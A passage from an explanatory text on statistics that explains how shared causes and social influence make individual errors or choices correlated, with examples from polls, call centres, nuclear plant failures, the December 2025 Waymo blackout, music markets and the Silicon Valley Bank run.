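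Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two members of the team behind the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination rates and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. A sample of ten people cannot rank the 50 states, and they estimated that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well as the survey did in late March 2021, over 70,000 earlier in the campaign and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

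They also showed that the data defect correlation can rise while people's willingness to answer stays the same. Suppose one half of the population is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. When 20% of the more responsive half are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey finds 18%. When 80% of them are, the true rate is 60% and the survey finds 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 with no change in who responds. A further objection is that d, when calculated from a survey's total error, also includes the effect of wrong answers. The Axios-Ipsos question asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with themselves as one option, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated.

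The objections limit what an effective sample size of ten means, but they don't make the survey's estimates of the national rate accurate. Even in the two-group example, the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45, and Bradley and colleagues had complained that the large surveys overstated the speed of vaccination. Later work supports both sides. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that in India about 25,000 answers to the same Facebook-based survey overestimated vaccination by 25 to 45 points and were typically as accurate as a random sample of two. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 5 to 20 points. For the change from one week to the next, however, the Indian answers were as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900, and the American answers as accurate as one of about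 10,000, compared with 15 for the vaccination rate itself. Subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes most of the error that the two share.

The effective sample size therefore depends on the question, and the same records can be equivalent to a sample of ten people for one question and ten thousand for another. Calculating d also requires outside information or assumptions, as Kawano and colleagues point out.

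### Polls that miss together

Researchers can also compare election polls with the actual result, and because many organisations poll the same race, they can separate each poll's own error from the error the polls share. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, did this for 4,221 polls of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014, all from the last three weeks of the campaign. The typical error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply. Intervals meant to contain the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls.

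The factor of two isn't a general rule, because bias does not shrink as a sample grows. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, accepted this objection in a discussion under the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026).

The error common to all polls of one race averaged 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar methods to guess who will vote, so unexpected turnout affects all their polls at once. Errors were also correlated between races in the same state, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.50.

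The ceiling of 1/ρ applies here too, with polls in place of people. A single Senate poll has a root-mean-square error of 3.7 points. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of about 2.6. The shared part is then about half of the total variance, so the correlation between the errors of two polls is about 0.5 and the ceiling is about 2. On this rough calculation, an average of a hundred Senate polls is worth about two independent ones. (The same formula gives an effective number of language models, which the section on AI and correlated behaviour discusses.)

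Close agreement between polls therefore gives little assurance that they are accurate. *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, 2025) covers 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, a period in which errors became smaller but more uniform. The polls of 2024 fit this pattern. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), examined 611 of them. They missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020. (An error in the margin is twice the error in one party's share.) But on average they overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, so most of the error was in one direction, as it had been in the two previous presidential elections. The task force found no evidence that pollsters had adjusted their results to match one another, but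 pollsters can make the same mistake without doing so. It thought that the wider use of political variables, such as past votes, had probably made the polls more alike.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, the shared error was in the other direction. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that national polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points while the result was heading for about 14, and attributes most of the miss to models of who would turn out. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compares five large pollsters' final surveys of six close Senate races and shows that every miss of more than 5 points understated support for the Democrats. Averaging polls did not help much either. The day after the vote, Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reported early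 counts showing that polling averages had favoured the losing candidates for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina.

In a general election, pollsters get thousands of interviews but only one new observation of the national error their polls share. AAPOR notes that polls have underestimated each party about equally often since the 1930s, so the latest error is a poor predictor of the next. A forecaster who corrected the 2026 polls by subtracting 2024's 2.7-point error would have increased the national error from about 5 points to nearly 8.

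## What happens when everyone reacts to the same event?

A common shock is an event that affects many people at once. It can lead them to act or err in the same way even if they have no contact with one another. If a news report says that accounts at a service may be at risk, many of its customers will call on the same day. Pollsters who never talk to each other can likewise all miss in the same direction, because one surprise in turnout affects all their polls.

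De Finetti's model fits this case if each day's conditions set θ, the chance of calling that all customers share. Given θ, customers decide independently. In the service example, suppose θ is 1% on ordinary days and 5% on one day in 1,000. The average chance p is then 1.004%, hardly more than before.

The distance between a day's total and its long-run mean has two parts:

S − np = (S − nθ) + n(θ − p).

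The first part comes from individual decisions and the second from the day's conditions. Whatever θ is, the first part averages zero, so the two parts have no covariance and their variances add up:

Var(S) = n × E[θ(1 − θ)] + n² × Var(θ).

With a million customers, the first term is about 9,900 and the second about 1.6 million. Dividing Var(θ), which is 0.0000016, by p(1 − p) gives a correlation between any two customers of only about 0.00016.

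The probability of overload is an average over the two kinds of day:

P(overload) = 0.999 × P(overload if θ is 1%) + 0.001 × P(overload if θ is 5%).

The first of these probabilities is 1.1 in a billion, as before. The second is practically 1, because the expected number of calls on a shock day is 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 218. So overload happens on one day in 1,000, or about once in 2.7 years instead of once in 2.5 million years. Raising the capacity from 10,600 calls to 40,000 would not make overload any rarer. A forecaster who knew in the morning that it was a shock day could still predict the total to within about 1%.

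Whatever we calculate about individual decisions, overload is at least as likely as a shock large enough to cause it. Here, a shock that raises everyone's chance from 1% to 1.1% is large enough. For the bound of "at most two in a billion per day" to hold, such shocks would have to occur less than once in about three million years.

The correlation says very little about how often overload happens. In each row of this table it is 0.00016.

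| Chance of calling | Days with overload | Expected calls on those days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.874% on half of days, 1.126% on the other half | 1 in 2 | 11,260 |
| 1%, but 5% on one day in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 1%, but 41% on one day in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 410,000 |

A bell curve with the correct mean and variance also gives a poor estimate of how often overload occurs. For the middle row, it predicts overload on one day in three, which is over 300 times too often, whereas assuming independence makes overload almost a million times too rare.

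Records may not help either. The probability that 1,000 days contain no shock is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case the daily totals vary exactly as much as they would if choices were independent, and Lexis's test detects no correlation. With one shock in the records, the estimated correlation is about 0.00016, and with two it is about twice that, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one or two days. Even after 1,000 days without a shock, a service cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that shocks come about once a year.

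### Correlation and extremes

Suppose the service splits its customers between two centres, each serving half a million people with a capacity of 5,300 calls. On ordinary days, the centres' call totals are independent. If one centre is overloaded, the chance that the other is too is about 0.001%, so each looks like a good backup. Once shocks are possible, that chance is 99%, because nearly every overload happens on a shock day.

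Over 1,000 quiet days, the correlation between the two centres' totals is roughly zero. Adding a single shock day raises it to about 0.99. This is much higher than the correlation between two customers because individual luck mostly cancels out within each centre. Neither number describes the situation well, since the centres vary independently on quiet days and fail together on the shock day.

Tail dependence measures how far extremes coincide. Pick a level for each of two quantities that it exceeds with the same small probability, such as 1%. Then find

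χ = P(the second exceeds its level, given that the first exceeds its own).

The coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of χ as the levels become more and more extreme. For independent quantities, χ equals the small probability itself, so the limit is zero. For the two centres, χ is close to 1 at the level of one day in 1,000. (The number of calls has a maximum, so for the service it makes more sense to quote χ at a chosen level than in the limit.)

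If two quantities jointly follow a bell curve with any correlation below 1, their tail dependence is zero, which means that χ, the chance that one is extreme when the other is, shrinks toward zero as the events get rarer. With a correlation of 0.5, χ is 13% for one-in-100 events, 5% for one-in-1,000 events and below 1% for one-in-a-million events. Using a joint bell curve therefore means assuming that the worst outcomes rarely coincide, as banks did in many of their credit models before 2008.

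Conversely, two prices can have zero correlation and still tend to make large moves on the same days. Suppose that each day they move independently, both with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 10 on turbulent days, which are one day in 100. Their correlation is zero because the direction of one price's move doesn't help predict the direction of the other's. But a move of more than 5 in either direction almost never happens on a calm day. If the first price moves that much, the day is almost certainly turbulent, and the chance that the second does too is 62%, compared with 0.6% across all days.

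Calm periods also understate correlation for a simpler reason. Let each person's behaviour be the sum of a shared influence and an independent personal part. The correlation between two people is then

ρ = (variance of the shared influence) / (variance of the shared influence + variance of the personal part).

If the shared influence has a variance of 1 in quiet times and the personal part has a variance of 9, the correlation is 0.1. If the standard deviation of the shared influence grows fivefold in a crisis, its variance becomes 25 and the correlation rises to 25/34, or about 0.74. This happens without anyone becoming more sensitive to the news or copying anyone else, so a jump in correlation during a crisis is not in itself evidence of imitation.

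### Common-cause failure

Engineers have the same problem with machines. Nuclear plants have duplicate pumps, valves and generators, so that one can take over when another fails. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as debris in the water supply or a faulty maintenance procedure, disables several of them.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect. It assumes that a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable every copy, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two parts fails with probability p when the plant needs it, then approximately

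P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is one in 1,000 and the parts are independent, both fail one time in a million. With β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second about 0.9 in a million, so both parts fail about one time in 20,000. The redundant pair therefore fails roughly 50 times as often as it would if the parts were independent. For failures this rare, β is also roughly the correlation between the two parts' failures.

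Better parts may not help much if the shared causes of failure remain. If engineers made independent faults ten times rarer, the probability of losing both parts would fall only from 51 to 50 in a million. Adding a third part would reduce the probability of losing all three to one in a billion if failures were independent, the figure aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures, but in the beta-factor model it stays at about one in 20,000.

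Estimates of β, the fraction of a part's failures that are shared, come from decades of failure reports. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compares several sets of American data. In groups of two parts, 4.7% of failure events between 1980 and 1995 disabled both, and the figure in later sets is between 1.7% and 4.1%. An event that disables both parts counts as a failure of each, so β is nearly twice these percentages, and a β of 5% corresponds to 2.6% of events.

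The same data show that the beta-factor model is too pessimistic about larger groups, because a shared cause often leaves some of the parts working. In the records for 1995–2005, about 0.6% of failure events in groups of three disabled all three parts, compared with 1.7% that disabled both parts in groups of two. On these figures, adding a third part roughly halves the chance that every part fails, whereas it would cut that chance by a factor of 1,000 if the parts failed independently.

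The type of cause also affects how often parts fail together. For pumps that fail to start, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1.1% of all events disable both of two pumps, compared with 3.5% of events with an environmental cause, such as fire, extreme temperature or debris. The paper also reports that common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Only two in the later period disabled every part in the group. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes the probabilities harder to estimate, and the researchers warn that they may need a new method.

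### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis then stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Individually, the cars mostly handled the blackout. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in uncertain cases, a car may send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. According to the post, the blackout caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog and, in some cases, delays that added to the congestion.

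The overload came hours after the blackout began. The utility said that a significant outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended rides.

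Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion or the behaviour of other drivers rather than dark signals. Some accounts of the event confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

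At a hearing in March 2026, the city's director of emergency management said that her department had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, states that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The blackout had thus overloaded two channels at once, the one cars used to ask for help and the one the city used to report stuck cars.

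Outside experts offered explanations before Waymo published its own. Some suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection to the remote workers, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, gave an explanation closer to Waymo's. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier.

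In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also speculated that requests may have exceeded the capacity to answer them, which Waymo has since confirmed. Smith further suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause, but Waymo has not confirmed this. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which workers answered requests may have mattered. Smith notes that this is hard to manage if the system treats each car as independent.

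The queue of requests is a capacity problem, as in the service example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. How often the cars request help is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose it.

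To see how the overload could arise, suppose each car asks for help once per hour of driving and each answer takes a worker one minute. The fleet then sends 3,000 requests an hour, and the workers can answer 4,200. If the cars ask independently, the hourly number of requests has a standard deviation of about 55. The spare capacity of 1,200 is nearly 22 standard deviations, so the staffing would seem generous to anyone judging from ordinary days.

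If a blackout affects 800 of these cars and each sends 2.5 requests an hour instead of one, the spare capacity is gone. If each sends four, the fleet sends 5,400 requests an hour and the backlog at first grows by 20 a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car sends no further requests. With a single queue for the whole fleet, the backlog levels off when over 450 cars are waiting and a request takes between six and seven minutes.

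Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, because a worker would have been free to answer at once. The 7,000 successful crossings show that a car could usually handle a dark signal, but the fleet's performance also depended on how many cars requested help in the same hour. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the city's hearing, said that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

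Waymo told regulators that it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address another blackout. In July 2026, Waymo cars were part of a traffic jam during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide rules on major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo's cars held up traffic on flooded streets in November, and that the company paused its entire San Francisco service the following week ahead of more storms.

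## What happens when people react to one another?

Social influence, where people change their behaviour because of what others do, can make people's choices correlated without any outside event. If a customer of the service calls and tells a friend, who then calls too, their calls have a positive covariance even though no news reached either of them. The total number of calls then depends on who reacts to whom as well as on what each person would do alone.

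### A riot of 100 or a riot of one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, one has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

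If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter concluded that inferring what people want from what a crowd does is hazardous, since newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

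To find the outcome for any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share s is rioting now, the share rioting in the next round is F(s), and the riot stops growing when F(s) = s.

In the uniform example, the size of a riot depends heavily on chance. Suppose 1% of a city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% contain one such person and nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city produce large riots.

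Evenly spread thresholds are a special case, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is small, few people start rioting and few join them. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Larger crowds would not remove this jump, because it comes from the shape of F and not from chance differences in who turns up.

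But the people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, which may make cascades easier to stop than they are in reality. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who occasionally join too early, fail to join or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. They used crowds of 100, with thresholds drawn from the bell curve at its critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest stalled. With occasional errors, everyone joined within 25 rounds in practically every crowd, because somebody eventually joined by chance and bridged the gap in thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only 10 rounds, but crowds of 10 remained hard to predict.

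Less predictable individuals can thus produce a more predictable total. But in crowds with far too few instigators, errors make the total less predictable. These crowds reliably stay quiet when people follow their thresholds exactly, but sometimes riot when people occasionally err. Both papers report calculations and simulations, and neither measures real people's thresholds.

### Chains of calls

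A branching model describes influence with a single number, r, the average number of further acts that each act directly prompts. One spontaneous call to the service leads to r more calls on average, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected length of the whole chain, including the first call, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

With r = 0.9, each spontaneous call starts a chain of 10 calls on average. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* gives another interpretation of r, as the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered.

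The variance takes a few more steps. Let T be the length of a chain, and let the number of calls that each call prompts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. Its variance equals its mean, r. Each prompted call starts a chain of its own, so

Var(T) = r × Var(T) + r × E[T]².

The first term comes from luck in how long those chains are, and the second from luck in how many there are. Since E[T] = 1/(1 − r), solving gives Var(T) = r/(1 − r)³, and adding the squared mean gives E[T²] = 1/(1 − r)³. If the number of spontaneous calls is also Poisson, with mean μ, the total has a mean of μ/(1 − r) and

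Var(S) = μ × E[T²] = (expected total) × 1/(1 − r)².

Without influence, the variance would equal the expected total, so influence multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − r)². *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) derives the same factor for a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. With r = 0.9, the variance is 100 times as large and the standard deviation 10 times as large.

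In the table, the service always expects 10,000 calls a day, and only the share that other calls prompt differs.

| r | Spontaneous calls | Average chain | Standard deviation of total | Capacity, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

At r = 0.5, overload happens on roughly one day in 600, and at r = 0.9, on about one day in four. The calculation lets a person call more than once, but this makes little difference when only about 1% of people call.

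Influence also makes the average more sensitive to small changes. With r = 0.9, an outside event that prompts 60 extra people to call leads to about 600 extra calls in total, which uses up the service's margin. If r rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the expected total rises from 10,000 calls to 11,111.

As long as r stays below 1, a larger population still makes the total more predictable. With 100 times as many customers and 100 times as many spontaneous calls, the standard deviation at r = 0.9 falls from 10% of the expected total to 1%. The correlation between two customers also falls, from about 0.0001 to 0.000001, because they are less likely to be in the same chain.

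When each person prompts more than one other on average, a chain of reactions can grow until it has reached a large share of the population. For example, a rumour might start with one person among a million, with everyone who hears it telling an average of 1.5 others, chosen at random. It has a 42% chance of dying out, usually after reaching a handful of people. Otherwise it reaches about 583,000. In a larger population, the rumour would still reach either almost nobody or about 58% of people.

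Hardiman and Bouchaud turn the variance formula round to estimate r from counts of events over long periods:

r ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

Earlier researchers estimated from price changes in futures on the S&P 500 share index that r rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010. They took this as a sign that automated trading had made the market react more to itself. Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the rise using windows of a fixed length, but with longer windows the estimate for 2010 approached 1. When they shortened the windows over the years to match the increasing speed of trading, the rise disappeared. They caution that the conclusion holds only if the model describes markets exactly.

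This caution matters because the formula attributes all excess variance to influence. If the service's daily totals have a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the formula gives r = 0.9. But totals vary by almost exactly the same amount when nobody influences anybody and everyone's chance of calling is 0.9% on some days and 1.1% on others. As the population grows, the relative error shrinks only if influence causes the excess variance. Researchers can also tell the two explanations apart by preventing some people from seeing what others do.

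### When a population has two stable averages

Influence can spread in chains from person to person, but people may also react to what they expect most others to do. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) shows when these expectations give the same population more than one possible average choice.

Each person chooses yes (+1) or no (−1). Let m be the average choice that people expect, between −1 and 1. A person's decision depends on a general leaning towards yes, h, on a desire to conform of strength J, and on a random personal taste. If tastes follow the logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, and h and J are measured relative to the spread of those tastes, then

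P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + Jm))).

The average choice is the probability of yes minus the probability of no, which equals tanh(h + Jm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Expectations are correct when the average people expect is also the one that results:

m = tanh(h + Jm).

The right-hand side, plotted against m, is a curve whose slope never exceeds J. If J is at most 1, the curve crosses the line where expectations are correct only once, so there is one possible average. If J is above 1 and people have no general leaning (h = 0), it crosses three times. The outer two crossings are stable, but the middle one is unstable because a small rise in what people expect produces a larger rise in what they do.

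A leaning in one direction delays the split. The table shows the equation's results for a population in which 55% would say yes if nobody cared about conforming.

| Desire to conform, J | Stable share saying yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 10% or 95% |

A second stable average appears when J is about 1.3. When J is 1.5, the tipping point between the two averages is about 40%. If people expect fewer than 40% to say yes, the share who say yes falls to 10%, even though a majority privately lean towards yes.

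Given their expectations, people choose independently, so with a million people the share stays within about 0.1 percentage points of either 10% or 95%. This is de Finetti's model with two possible values of θ, except that people's expectations of one another determine which value applies. If both values are equally likely, the correlation between any two people's choices is about 0.72. As in the example where the chance of calling changes each January, nobody could tell from records of the 10% years alone that 95% was possible.

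### One music market, eight histories

Real markets have only one history, so observers cannot tell whether a hit song would still have succeeded if events had gone differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

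The researchers ran two experiments, one after the other, and in each they assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. In the independent group, which had about 1,400 visitors, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight groups, called "worlds", they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors and began with zero downloads. The first experiment showed the songs in random order. In the second, each of the eight worlds sorted them by popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

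Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. They defined a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between two worlds, and averaged this over all 48 songs. To measure unpredictability without influence, they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, which differ only by chance, and compared them in the same way.

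Both measures were higher with influence than without it in both experiments. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts (2009), reports Gini coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42 for the eight worlds of the first experiment and 0.45 to 0.56 for those of the second. The independent group in the second experiment had a coefficient of 0.19. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although the evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). Visitors used the counts. When the list was sorted by popularity, nearly half of them listened to the top song and about 5% to a song in the middle.

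The songs' appeal still mattered. The best songs, judged by downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Averaging over worlds also made the results much more stable, and songs' average ranks in the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A forecaster could therefore predict a song's average success fairly well, but a record company releases a song in only one world, where its success may differ from that average.

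The total number of downloads hardly changed. Visitors to the influence worlds downloaded 1.2 songs each in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 in the independent groups. Influence mostly changed which songs people downloaded. A company may therefore find it no harder to predict how much traffic its servers must carry than it would without influence, but a band would find it much harder to predict its share of the downloads.

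Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors. Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability seemed lower. They suspect this was because the new visitors listened to twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The worlds were small and artificial, and visitors could not talk to one another. The researchers expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and media attention.

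### Does influence make a crowd less accurate?

When people answer questions of fact, researchers can check whether influence moves the crowd's average towards the truth or away from it. They can't do this for songs, because songs have no correct market share.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or neither, depending on the question.

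The analysis uses an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = (average squared error of individuals) − (variance of the estimates).

The variance here measures the group's diversity. If people's estimates move closer together but their average stays the same, individuals become more accurate on average, but the group's average does not. Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other answers greatly reduced diversity without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. (They worked with logarithms because a few enormous guesses distorted ordinary averages. The students' mean estimate of assaults, for example, was 135,051, when the true number was 9,272.) The students also became more confident. Taking their agreement as a sign of accuracy would be the same mistake as trusting polls because they agree.

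Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that the result depends on who influences whom. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone in the decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while one person in the centralised network had far more influence than the rest. The control group saw no other answers. In decentralised networks, influence reliably made the group's average more accurate.

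Their explanation is that people with better estimates tend to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100, one person guesses 110 and another 170, and both then see the average of 140. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards it and the second moves halfway, they end up at 113 and 155, and the new average is 134. If both had moved by the same fraction, the average would have stayed at 140. Becker (2018) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that in centralised networks the group's accuracy depends instead on that of its most influential members.

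A central figure limits a group's effective sample size. If the group's final answer gives one person's estimate a weight of one third and spreads the other two thirds evenly over everybody, its variance cannot fall below (1/3)² = 1/9 of one person's variance. However many members the group has, its answer is no more precise than the average of nine independent estimates.

However, lower variance is not always better. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Decentralised groups did better when first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, but centralised groups did better when a few estimates were extremely large, as they were in most of the tasks. This is because a plain average includes all the extreme guesses, while a randomly chosen central person is unlikely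 to have made one. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model, in which a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps.

Even where influence makes a group's average more accurate, its members' answers are correlated afterwards, so they count as fewer independent estimates.

### A bank that is safe until people doubt it

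According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on segregation Granovetter adapted, included bank runs among the applications of this kind of model. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. In their model, a bank promises that depositors can withdraw their money whenever they want, but invests most of it in projects that pay off only later. This works because few people need their money at the same time.

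Suppose a bank has a million depositors who each put in $1,000. Each depositor has an independent 20% chance of needing the money early. The bank pays $1,100 to anyone who withdraws early. Its investments are worth $1,000 per depositor if it sells them early and $1,500 if it waits. If only the 20% who need money early withdraw, the bank sells investments worth $220 per depositor to pay them. The remaining $780 grows to $1,170, which gives each of the other 80% about $1,460. That is more than the $1,100 they would get by withdrawing early, so everyone who can wait does.

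But if everyone withdraws, the bank owes $1,100 per depositor and can raise only $1,000. It runs out of money after paying about 91% of them, and the rest get nothing. Anyone who expects this has reason to try to be among the first in the queue. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by acting differently if the others don't change what they do.

The point at which waiting stops being worthwhile follows from the same figures. If a share f withdraws early, those who wait receive

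$1,500 × (1 − 1.1f)/(1 − f),

which falls below $1,100 once f exceeds about 73%. Under independence, the share of early withdrawals has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, so 73% is more than 1,300 standard deviations away. A tail bound based on independent needs would put the probability of a run at practically zero. Yet the bound covers only people who withdraw because they need the money, and in a run most people withdraw because they expect others to.

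Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in this way in March 2023. At the end of 2022 it held about $173 billion in deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, 94% of them were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the federal limit of $250,000 per depositor. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. On Wednesday 8 March, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise more than $2 billion in new capital.

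On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, for a two-day total of about 85% of its deposits, but regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed.

Thursday's withdrawals were far from independent. If 40,000 customers with equal deposits each had a 1% chance of emptying their account on a given day, independently of one another, expected withdrawals would be $1.7 billion a day, with a standard deviation of about $86 million. Thursday's total would then be more than 400 standard deviations above the mean.

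Influence was probably not the only cause. Wednesday's announcement reached all customers at once, and the bank was weak. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. A customer could have left because of these losses without thinking about other customers.

Comparisons with other banks suggest that the losses alone do not explain the run. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang and colleagues calculated that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank and about 10% had less capital, but only 1% relied more on uninsured deposits. Unlike insured customers, who get paid whatever the others do, uninsured customers may lose money if they withdraw late. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers also shared investors, some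 of whom advised them to move their money, so warnings spread quickly.

On Sunday 12 March, the US government announced that it would protect all of the bank's depositors, including the uninsured. After that, depositors didn't have to guess what the others would do.

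## What happens when a few people or firms make up most of the total?

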